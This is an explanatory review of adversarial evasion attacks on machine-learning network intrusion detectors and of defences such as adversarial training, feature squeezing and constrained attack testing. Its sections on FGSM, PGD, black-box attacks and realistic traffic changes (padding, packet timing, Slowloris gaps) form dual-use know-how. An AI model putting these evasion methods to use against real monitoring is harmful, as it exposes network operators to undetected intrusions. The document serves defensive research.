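# Adversarial training, feature squeezing and input sanitisation as defences for tabular intrusion detectors

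## Flow records, detectors and evasion attacks

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Signatures cause few false alarms, but they miss new attacks and experts have to keep them up to date. According to Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, developers have turned to machine learning to reduce that dependence on experts. They train a classifier on examples of benign and malicious traffic, then use it to classify new traffic.

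An attacker can slightly alter malicious traffic until the classifier labels it benign. Adversarial training, feature squeezing and input sanitisation are defences against such alterations. Adversarial training trains the classifier on altered samples with their correct labels. Feature squeezing reduces the precision of input values, so that small alterations disappear or become detectable. Input sanitisation scales, checks, filters or reconstructs an input before it reaches the classifier.

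### From packets to a row of numbers

Many of these detectors read flow records instead of packets. A flow record is a single row that summarises the packets of one connection, and a program called a flow exporter produces it. For a connection that lasts 2 seconds and carries 10 packets and 4,000 bytes, the exporter stores those three numbers and derives others from them: 400 bytes per packet, 2,000 bytes per second and 5 packets per second. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) points out that duration, packet count and size are so common in detectors that an outsider can assume a detector uses them. CICFlowMeter, a popular exporter, produces about 80 columns, including separate statistics for each direction and for the gaps between packets.

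The table of such rows is called the feature space, and the packets are the problem space. An attacker changes packets, but many experiments alter the table directly and can therefore create rows that no real connection could produce.

Four public datasets recur in this research. NSL-KDD is derived from the data of a 1999 competition, and CTU-13 holds thirteen captures of botnet traffic from the Czech Technical University. CIC-IDS2017 covers five days of staged traffic, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats the exercise on a cloud network with hundreds of hosts. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) recounts that users of the two CIC sets have reported duplicated packets, wrongly built flows, incoherent timestamps and labelling errors. Other researchers have since released repaired versions. One serious fault is that the FTP password-guessing traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains only packets that open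 or reset a connection, so *NetSentry* (2022) recorded its own.

### How a classifier reads the row

Columns in bytes hold much larger numbers than columns in seconds, so designers usually standardise each column first by subtracting its training-data mean and dividing by its training-data standard deviation. If byte counts have a standard deviation of 5,000, a change of 0.1 on the standardised scale is 500 bytes, which moves the example record from 4,000 bytes to 4,500 or 3,500.

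A neural network passes the standardised numbers through several layers and outputs one score per class. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's inputs measures how fast the loss would rise if, for example, the byte count increased slightly. An attacker can use this gradient to fool the network.

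A decision tree classifies a record by comparing its features with thresholds. One node might separate records above 1,800 bytes per second from the rest, the next might split those at a duration of 1.5 seconds, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the class. A random forest trains many trees on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. XGBoost, the other common ensemble, adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Debicha and colleagues prefer both ensembles to deep networks for small devices because they are more accurate on tabular data and need less computation. The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For instance, raising the example record from 2,000 to 2,100 bytes per second has no effect unless some tree has a threshold in between.

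### Evasion and the kinds of attacker

An evasion attack changes an input after training so that the detector classes malicious traffic as benign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants bad samples in the training data, and the detector learns wrong patterns from them. Debicha and colleagues consider evasion more feasible because outsiders seldom have access to the training data.

The altered input is called an adversarial sample, and the perturbation budget ε limits its distance from the original. A common measure of this distance is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one feature. A budget of 0.1 then allows every standardised column to change by up to 0.1 at the same time.

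A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs, which may be confidence scores or only the final label. An attacker who cannot query the detector can train a substitute on similar traffic, craft samples that fool the substitute, and rely on them to transfer, which means fooling the real detector too.

A static attacker ignores the defence, for instance by crafting samples against the undefended model and sending them to the defended one. An adaptive attacker takes the defence into account, so if the detector rounds its inputs, the attacker looks for changes that survive rounding. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) argue that a realistic assessment needs adaptive attacks as well as tests on undefended models.

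### Attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest white-box attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the flow record, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Suppose the gradient is positive for duration and negative for byte count, and durations have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. With ε = 0.1, the example record becomes 3 seconds long and shrinks to 3,500 bytes. Carlini and Wagner (2016) observe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM is designed to be fast rather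 than to find the smallest change that would work.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π clips every feature to within ε of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step because the direction that raises the loss fastest may change as the input moves. PGD became the usual test of robustness after Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their training method on it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

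### Attacks on trees

Neither formula applies directly to a tree ensemble, because it has no useful gradient. An attacker can instead craft samples against a neural network and transfer them to the ensemble, or query the ensemble and use its outputs to infer which direction to perturb the input.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient from confidence scores. The attack queries the classifier with one feature slightly raised, then slightly lowered, and approximates the slope by dividing the difference in scores by the distance between the two values. A full pass over an 80-column flow record takes 160 queries, compared with 536,406 for one image on a large vision network. ZOO works in principle on any classifier that returns scores, but on trees the change must be large enough to put the two values on opposite sides of a threshold. The original experiments used a change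 of 0.0001, at which both values will usually fall between the same thresholds and return the same score, making the estimated slope zero.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the detector's output labels. It starts from a record that the detector already classifies as benign and uses binary search along the line between that record and the malicious one to find the boundary where the label flips. At the boundary, it tries many small random changes and averages them, counting those that give a benign label as positive and the others as negative. The average points towards the benign side. The attack takes a step in that direction, uses binary search to move back towards the malicious record, and repeats the cycle to bring the adversarial sample closer to that record.

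The procedure does not require a gradient, so it runs on a forest without modification. If the nearest boundary is a threshold on duration, only random changes that lengthen the flow flip the label, so the average leans towards longer durations. However, the proof that the method converges assumes a smooth boundary, so it does not cover forests, whose boundaries are stepped.

### Measuring the damage

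Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test samples that the detector classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified samples that the attack causes the detector to misclassify. Some papers divide by all adversarial samples instead, and Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that robust accuracy and attack success rate then add up to 100% only if the detector classified every sample correctly before the attack. Operators also care about the detection rate, which is the share of malicious flows that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of benign flows that it flags.

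Suppose a test set holds 800 benign and 200 malicious records, and the detector flags 190 of the malicious ones and 8 of the benign ones. Its detection rate is 95%, its false positive rate is 1% and its clean accuracy is 98.2%. An attacker then alters the malicious flows and gets 95 of the 190 past the detector. The attack success rate on those 190 flows is 50% and the detection rate drops to 47.5%, but accuracy over the whole test set is still 88.7% because the benign records are unchanged.

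### How undefended detectors fare

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked three kinds of undefended detector. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.23 million flows from networked household and industrial-style devices, with benign traffic and eleven types of attack. Each record had 30 features, and 246,283 flows were held back for testing. One detector was a random forest. Another was an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, which received each record as a sequence of length one. They call the third a convolutional network (CNN), although it consists of six fully connected layers with no convolution.

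Both networks were attacked with white-box FGSM and 40-step PGD. The forest was tested on the samples crafted against the so-called CNN, a pure transfer attack. Accuracy was as follows.

| Attack | ε | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
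| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest, the best detector on clean traffic, lost 73 points at the smallest budget. For comparison, labelling every flow benign would score 26.9% on this test set. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the forest's thresholds, which a tiny change can cross, and recommend the CNN for production.

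That recommendation goes further than the experiment supports. The 30 inputs included the flow's identifier and timestamp, both converted to numbers, and the attacks could alter all 30. Staged attacks tend to run at set times, so a forest may separate the classes largely by timestamp, and shifting the timestamp by a hundredth of a standard deviation could then ruin its accuracy. The accuracy figures also cover all twelve classes, so a port scan mistaken for another kind of scan counts as an error, though it would still raise an alarm.

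In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) found the opposite ranking. The study used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, dropped identifiers, addresses, ports and timestamps, and allowed changes to only 42 of the remaining 82 features. Each detector's alarm threshold gave a false positive rate of about 1%. The ε values are not directly comparable with those in the table because Zaro set the budgets on a logarithmic scale, where ε = 0.2 lets a typical feature grow by a factor of 1.9 and ε = 0.5 by a factor of 5.

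Under a black-box attack on their confidence scores, all four detectors flagged more than 90% of malicious flows when the perturbation size ε was 0.2. At ε = 0.5, the random forest still flagged 99.8% and XGBoost 99.3%, but the convolutional network fell to 18.7% and the transformer to 66.7%. Random changes of the same size lowered the two networks' detection rates by only a few points, so the direction of the changes caused most of the drop.

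A weak attack could have made the trees look more robust than they were, so Zaro also ran an exact search of all changes within the budget on a smaller sample of flows. At ε = 0.5, the search proved that no evasion existed for at least 98.8% of the forest's flows and 99.3% of XGBoost's. For tree ensembles, this is stronger evidence than a transfer attack on records that contain timestamps, although it comes from a single-author preprint. The two studies differ in dataset, features, attack and measure, so nobody can yet say which difference reversed the ranking. In both, an undefended neural network fails badly once the budget is large enough. Zaro tentatively suggests that the trees resisted evasion because many of their splits use the server's replies and the TCP flags, which the attacker in this experiment could not change, but this explanation has not yet been tested.

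## Which changes an attacker can make to a flow record

Zaro's explanation for why trees are robust depends on which columns an attacker can change. Researchers who edit the table freely in an experiment can count evasions that could never happen on a network.

### The set of feasible records

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes the step from problem space to feature space as a function that maps each real object to a row of numbers. Real objects obey certain rules, so their rows do too. These rules are the domain constraints, and Ω denotes the full set.

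Four types of constraint can define which changes an attacker can make to a flow record. Immutability constraints list the features that the attacker cannot change. Boundary constraints set limits, such as a packet length of at least zero. Type constraints require, for instance, that a packet count is a whole number. Relationship constraints link several features, for example by requiring that mean packet size equals bytes divided by packets.

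The attacker then searches for a change δ to the record x that meets three conditions:

$$\arg\max_{c}\, h_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \models \Omega$$

Here h_c is the detector's score for class c and y is the correct label, so the first condition means the detector misclassifies the record. The second keeps the change within the perturbation budget. The third, which image attacks lack, requires the altered record to satisfy every constraint in Ω. Real traffic always satisfies Ω, but a record that satisfies Ω may still be impossible, because Ω may be missing some constraints.

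### What the attacker controls

An attacker directly controls only a few quantities. *Adv-Bot* (Debicha et al., 2023), a botnet attack, changes only duration, packet count and byte count. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) describes an attacker who delays packets, injects or withholds them, and expands or compresses their contents.

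Many other columns are calculated from these. Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 bytes of padding to the 2-second example flow from the previous section. The table shows two ways of sending that padding and compares them with an attack that edits only the mean packet size.

| Record | Packets | Bytes | Bytes per packet | Bytes per second | Packets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 5 |
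| Padding inside the existing packets | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 5 |
| Padding in two extra packets | 12 | 5,000 | 417 | 2,500 | 6 |
| Only the mean packet size edited | 10 | 4,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 5 |

No traffic could generate the last row, because ten packets with a mean of 500 bytes carry 5,000 bytes, not 4,000.

FGSM will usually produce rows of this kind. In the earlier example, a step of ε = 0.1 lengthened the flow to 3 seconds and shrank it to 3,500 bytes. A real flow with those values would carry 1,167 bytes per second, 833 fewer than before. But FGSM moves the rate column by a tenth of that column's standard deviation, so the new row is consistent only if the standard deviation happens to be about 8,333 bytes per second and the gradient for that column is negative.

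An attacker usually cannot set backward features directly, because they describe the packets that the destination sends back. The number, size and timing of these packets depend on how the target responds, although an attacker may influence them indirectly, for example by requesting a larger file. However, a botnet operator who runs both the infected machine and its control server decides what both sides send. The list of immutable features therefore depends on the attack and cannot be fixed for a whole dataset.

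The choice of which features an attack may change also affects how to read the two studies of undefended detectors. Unlike Zaro, Raj and colleagues let the attack alter every feature, so part of the collapse they measured may come from rows that no attacker could produce.

### Possible traffic that does no harm

A record can describe possible traffic and still be useless to the attacker. *SoK* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023), a review of realistic attacks on intrusion detectors, gives the example of Slowloris, which ties up a web server by opening many connections and keeping each one alive for as long as possible. The attacker sends packets at irregular gaps of 20 to 30 seconds. The server closes any connection after 30 seconds of inactivity, so longer gaps would lose the connections.

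Suppose an algorithm alters the columns for the shortest and longest gaps between packets. Gaps of 22 to 28 seconds give a working Slowloris flow. Gaps of 18 to 32 seconds are possible but harmless, because the server closes the connection before the 32-second gap ends. A shortest gap of 26 seconds with a longest gap of 24 is impossible. A rule that the minimum cannot exceed the maximum excludes the impossible record but allows the harmless flow. Writing a rule to exclude the harmless flow requires knowing the server's timeout.

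The attacker also has to find packets that produce the desired row. A careless change to a length or flag in a packet header invalidates the header, so the destination discards the packet. Changing the contents of a database injection attack will probably break it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduced the term "side-effect features" for columns that change only because the altered object has to remain valid. If the attacker pads the example flow to raise its mean packet size, the byte rate also rises, even if that makes the detector more likely to flag the flow.

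Building and replaying real traffic for every test takes a lot of work. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier version of the work by Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), therefore alters the table directly and enforces the constraints there. It cites previous experiments, including some on botnet detection, which suggest that this approximates a problem-space attack with a fraction of the work. The quality of the list of constraints limits how close the approximation can be.

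### Why image-style distances fit badly

Researchers took the perturbation budget from image recognition. Every pixel is a number from 0 to 255, and if no pixel changes much, a person still sees the same picture. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that in tabular data, numerical closeness does not guarantee that the record still means the same thing.

A table mixes different types of data, so the numerical size of a change doesn't always show how much it matters. Internet packets identify TCP by the protocol number 6 and UDP by 17. Changing 6 to 7 is a smaller numerical step than changing 6 to 17, but either change means the flow is no longer TCP, and Slowloris, which needs TCP, would stop working.

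Columns also have different scales, and rescaling them only partly helps because the scale depends on the data. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, elShehaby and Matrawy found a packet-length column that reached about 6,000 bytes because of four samples among millions. Without those four, the maximum was 1,500. If the column were scaled by its range, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could change it by about 600 bytes with those samples included and 150 bytes without them.

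Altered flow records also have no human viewer to deceive, unlike altered photographs. The attacker needs the attack to keep working without using too many resources, and the distance between the original and altered records is a poor guide to either requirement. A thousand bytes of padding uses little bandwidth on most links, while two extra seconds between packets can end a Slowloris connection. Simonetto and colleagues still limit the distance, because human analysts check some decisions by hand in critical systems. They add that nobody has compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tabular data with human judgement.

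### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) searches the feasible set first with fast gradient steps, then with a slower genetic search on the records where those steps failed.

The gradient stage adapts PGD. Its loss function subtracts a penalty for every broken constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = l(h(x), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

The term l is the usual classification loss, which the attack tries to raise. The penalty is zero if the record satisfies the constraint ω_i and otherwise measures how far the record is from satisfying it. If a constraint requires two quantities to be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them, so the impossible row in the table above has a penalty of 100 before any scaling. If a constraint requires a to be at most b, the penalty for violating it is a − b.

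At each iteration, the attack takes a step along the gradient of this loss, moves the record back within ε of the original if necessary, and then recalculates any feature that a constraint defines as a formula of other features. In the impossible row, this repair would set the mean packet size back to 400, so the attack can raise that mean only by changing the byte or packet count.

The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each update also carries over part of the previous movement. The attack runs twice, starting once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, because the gradient near the original may lead only to invalid records.

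The second stage is a genetic algorithm called MOEVA. It keeps a population of altered versions of one record, combines and mutates them to produce offspring, and carries the best into the next generation. It ranks them by the probability the detector assigns to the wrong class, how close they are to the original and how nearly they satisfy the constraints. MOEVA uses the detector's output probabilities but no gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles. The 2023 version ran 100 generations with 100 offspring each, or 10,000 calls to the detector.

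Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on four datasets. One was a version of CTU-13 with 360 linear constraints, in which each row gives counts of different kinds of connections instead of describing a single flow. They attacked five neural networks designed for tabular data, altering only botnet records. The L2 norm of the changes to a record (the square root of the sum of their squares) could be at most 0.5. They counted any invalid record as a failed attack. The table shows the share of botnet records that each network classified correctly.

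| Network | No attack | Gradient stage only | Full CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

The gradient stage of the attack had no effect on the five botnet detectors, although it cut TabTransformer's accuracy on phishing addresses from 93.6% to 10.9%. Testing with gradients alone would have made all five look robust, including TabNet, which the genetic search defeated completely.

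Even the full attack understated the weakness of two networks. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 generations instead of 100, the robust accuracy of RLN and VIME also fell to zero, while TabTransformer and STG kept theirs. Raising the permitted distance ε made little difference on this dataset. Search effort mattered far more, so reports of robust accuracy need to state it.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* proposes its attack, CAA, as the minimum test for any new defence on tabular data. *TabularBench*, a public benchmark, likewise discards adversarial samples that break the constraints.

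### Whether real attackers work this way

CAA needs gradients or thousands of queries, and several researchers doubt that a real attacker has either. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial samples or gradient computations.

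They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. They then studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

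This is good evidence that simple methods often suffice, but none of it concerns network intrusion. The phishing samples included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so they leave out every page it confidently passed as harmless. Incident databases also omit evasions that nobody notices. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

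elShehaby and Matrawy list what an attacker would need against an intrusion detector: write access to the feature table, knowledge of which features the detector uses, and access to its output. An outsider lacks all three, the last because detectors report to administrators rather than to the sender. An intruder who could read the alerts could adjust the traffic by trial and error to evade detection, without needing gradients.

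They then examine three kinds of attack that avoid most of these obstacles, and they find a difficulty with each:

- An attacker can add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the detector. This preserves the attack, but the padding can make the traffic easier to detect.
- An attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from response times, processor load and dropped packets. These signals also vary with ordinary network load, and collecting them takes long enough to risk discovery.
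- An attacker can train a substitute, as in *Adv-Bot*. That experiment assumed access to half of the target's training data.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes from the same argument that most defences against gradient-based attacks add too little protection in this field to justify their drawbacks.

The opposing view is that a defence should face the strongest attack available, because attackers may find substitutes for whatever they lack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best one at each step. The CTU-13 results support part of this view, since the search that defeated TabNet used no gradients. But it used thousands of probability scores, which a deployed intrusion detector does not give to outsiders. An attacker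 would have to run the search on a substitute model and hope that the resulting samples also evade the real detector. The experiment did not test whether they would.

The sceptics, elShehaby and Matrawy, also assumed the worst case when they tested whether regular retraining weakens attacks. They gave the attacker full access to three detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and let it alter any feature, reasoning that a measure that works against such an attacker should work against weaker ones. FGSM, PGD and a related iterative attack badly damaged all three detectors when they used current gradients. After one daily retraining on fresh data, accuracy stayed above 90% against attacks based on the previous day's gradients.

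The recovery shows that an attack can fail when the attacker's knowledge is out of date, but it does not show that the retrained detectors are robust. Nobody attacked them with fresh gradients, or with samples from a substitute trained on equally recent traffic. The experiment also covered only three days of a staged dataset, whose traffic may change more from day to day than traffic on an ordinary network.

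The disagreement arises partly because the two sides consider different quantities. Apruzzese and colleagues ask how likely an attack is and what resources it requires, and they see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. A worst-case test measures how much damage is possible within a stated set of changes. If a detector passes a sufficiently thorough test, weaker attackers limited to the same changes should not succeed either, but a failed test does not show how well an attacker with limited knowledge would do.

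Simonetto and colleagues address that gap with ten scenarios that vary the attacker's access to the model, the training data and the domain constraints. The scenarios range from an attacker who has all three to one who has only data from a similar source and must train a substitute model without knowing the constraints. Testing the same detector in all ten would show its operator how much of the damage depends on knowledge that an outsider is unlikely to have.

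## Why training on adversarial samples helps

In ordinary training, a detector is trained only on recorded traffic. If an attacker pads a malicious flow until it differs slightly from every recorded one, the detector has no training example that shows how to classify it. Adversarial training adds slightly altered flows like this to the training data, with their original labels.

### The min-max objective

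Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the worst version of each record within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here D is the distribution of labelled flows, and E is the average over D. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change δ that raises the loss most without moving any feature by more than ε. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

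Finding the exact worst-case perturbation of each training sample takes too long for most neural networks, so adversarial training approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). If PGD finds perturbations much weaker than the worst case, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, set out a complete training loop for an intrusion detector. Leaving aside some extra loss terms, one step goes as follows:

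1. The program takes a batch of 64 flow records with their labels.
2. It runs ten steps of PGD on each record, using the gradients of the network as it stands at that moment.
3. It passes the original and the altered records through the network and averages the two losses. An altered malicious flow still counts as malicious.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce this average, then takes the next batch.

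The next batch faces an attack on the updated network. If the update has closed one gap, PGD can search for another.

The loop also raises the budget, ε, as training proceeds. With a final ε of 0.3 and 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the first epoch allows changes of up to 0.015 and the tenth allows up to 0.15. This schedule, called curriculum training, lets the network adapt to small changes before it is trained on larger ones.

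### Training, retraining and fine-tuning

The term "adversarial training" often covers several procedures. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three of them:

| Procedure | When the program generates adversarial samples | Which model they target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Throughout training | The current model |
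| Adversarial retraining | Once, after ordinary training | The undefended model |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | During the last epochs, after some ordinary ones | The current model |

Most intrusion-detection papers use retraining but usually call it adversarial training. Retraining is the easiest to set up, because the adversarial samples are just extra rows in the training table. It also works with any classifier, including tree ensembles.

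The weakness of retraining on adversarial samples is that they target the model as it was before retraining. The retrained model has different gradients and may have different vulnerabilities. Testing its robustness therefore requires new samples crafted against it, because a test on the old samples only measures whether it has learned them.

Some researchers try to cover more of a detector's weaknesses by training it on samples from several attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Haroon and Ali generated samples with four methods and used them both to train an ensemble and to choose which algorithms to include in it.

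### The worst case for a linear detector

A linear detector is simple enough to solve the inner problem by hand. It multiplies each standardised feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant b, and flags the flow if the total is positive. For a malicious flow, this total is the margin by which the detector gets the answer right:

$$m(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Changing feature i by δ_i changes the margin by w_i δ_i. The most harmful change is −ε if the weight is positive and +ε if it is negative. Either way, the margin falls by ε times the absolute value of the weight. The attacker can do this to every feature at once, so the losses add up:

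$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} m(x+\delta) = m(x) - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

FGSM makes exactly these changes, so on a linear detector a single FGSM step finds the worst case.

Suppose a malicious flow has standardised values of 0.18 for duration and 0.07 for byte count. One detector gives each feature a weight of 4. Another gives duration a weight of 5 and ignores the byte count. Both detectors have b = 0, and the attacker has a budget of ε = 0.15.

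| | Weights (4, 4) | Weights (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the original flow | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 8 | 5 |
| Margin lost to the attack | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Margin after the attack | −0.2 | 0.15 |
| Outcome | Flow evades | Flow caught |

The detector that uses both features has the larger margin on the original flow, so ordinary training would select it. Adversarial training would select the duration-only detector because it does better under attack.

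The byte count causes the reversal. Its original value of 0.07 indicates malicious traffic, but the attacker can shift it by more than 0.07. The attack lowers it to −0.08, which changes its contribution to the margin from +0.28 to −0.32. Duration falls from 0.18 to 0.03 but still indicates malicious traffic.

A detector that adds up dozens of weak clues like this byte count can be very accurate on clean traffic because the clues reinforce each other, but an attacker can reverse them all at once. Adversarial training reduces the weights on these clues and makes the detector rely more on features that separate the classes by more than ε.

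This argument assumes that the attacker can change every feature. Suppose the weaker clue were the size of the server's replies, which the attacker cannot set. The detector with weights (4, 4) would then lose 0.6 and keep a margin of 0.4, well above the duration-only detector's 0.15. But if the training attack altered every column, it would push the detector towards duration alone and away from a feature that the attacker cannot change. The domain constraints therefore matter in training as well as in testing.

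A neural network is roughly linear only in a small region around each record, where the gradient acts as the weights of a linear model. Adversarial training therefore uses PGD, which recomputes the gradient over several small steps, instead of a single FGSM step.

### Worst-case samples and random noise

Random noise would take less computation than adversarial samples to fill in the points around each record. With two features, it sometimes exposes the same weakness. If each feature of the example flow moves up or down by 0.15 at random, both move down a quarter of the time, and the detector with weights (4, 4) then misses the flow.

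With more features, this becomes extremely unlikely. Suppose a detector has 80 columns, each with a weight of 0.1, and a malicious flow has a margin of 1.0. The absolute weights add up to 8, so the worst case again lowers the margin by 1.2 and the flow evades detection. Random changes of 0.15 mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by about 0.13. To evade detection, at least 74 of the 80 columns would have to move in the direction that lowers the margin by chance.

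Experiments on real detectors show a similar gap. Zaro found that the convolutional network detected 96.7% of malicious flows after random changes at ε = 0.5, but only 22.0% after white-box PGD at the same ε. The transformer detected 98.8% after random changes and 82.4% after PGD. Training a network on random noise therefore exposes it to few of the samples that would fool it.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, describes Gaussian data augmentation as a defence that adds noisy copies of the original samples to the training set. The noise comes from a normal distribution and does not depend on any particular attack. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) recommends the method partly because drawing random numbers takes much less computation than crafting adversarial samples.

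The same name can also refer to a way of processing inputs. *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023) adds noise to the records that the detector is about to classify, which does not train the detector.

*A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, July 2026) combined Gaussian augmentation with adversarial training. The reasoning was that noise lightly covers many of the directions in which an input can change, while adversarial samples cover the directions that specific attacks use. The tests used FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label.

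| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with hybrid defence |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.5% | 96.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 49.6% | 89.2% |

These figures are for the two methods combined, so they do not show how much the noise contributed. Given the cancellation in the 80-column example, adversarial samples may account for most of the effect. Training the same detector with each method alone would test this.

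The tests also used very small values, between 0.0001 and 0.0009, for the attack budget and the noise factor. If the columns were standardised, a change of 0.0009 would alter a byte count with a standard deviation of 5,000 by 4.5 bytes. An attacker can easily add more padding than that, so the results provide little evidence about larger changes.

### How retraining changes a tree

A tree ensemble has no useful gradient, so its trainer has to obtain adversarial samples by transferring them from another model, querying the ensemble or searching its thresholds.

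Zaro tested the undefended trees with a threshold search. For each feature the attacker could change, the program listed the ensemble's thresholds within ε of the flow's value. It tried values just below and just above up to 24 of these thresholds, and both ends of the permitted range, then kept the value that gave the lowest malicious score. It went through all the features three times. A trainer could add the successful samples to the training data, though Zaro did not.

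Retraining changes where the trees split. Suppose every benign flow in the training data has a rate of at most 1,600 bytes per second and every malicious flow has a rate of at least 2,000. A simple tree might split halfway, at 1,800. An attacker then slows a malicious flow to 1,700 and evades detection. If the trainer adds this flow to the training data, labelled malicious, and refits the tree, the split moves to 1,650 and the tree catches the altered flow.

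Retraining moves the threshold only as far as the new samples require, so an attacker who slows the flow to 1,640 still evades the retrained tree. The trainer can generate new samples and retrain again, but must refit the whole ensemble from scratch each time, whereas with a neural network the trainer can make a small adjustment after each batch.

Suppose the attacker slows the flow to 1,500 instead. The new sample lies among benign flows, and no single threshold on the rate can separate it from them. The learning algorithm has to split on another column, such as one describing the server's replies, much as a linear detector reduces the weight on an unreliable feature. If no other column separates the flows either, the tree has to misclassify some of them.

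In *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino (2023) used adversarial samples to retrain random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM, the last two of which build trees one after another. The method that generated the samples makes small changes that respect the rules of the network and the requirements of each type of attack. The retrained ensembles resisted adversarial samples better and still performed well on ordinary traffic from networked devices.

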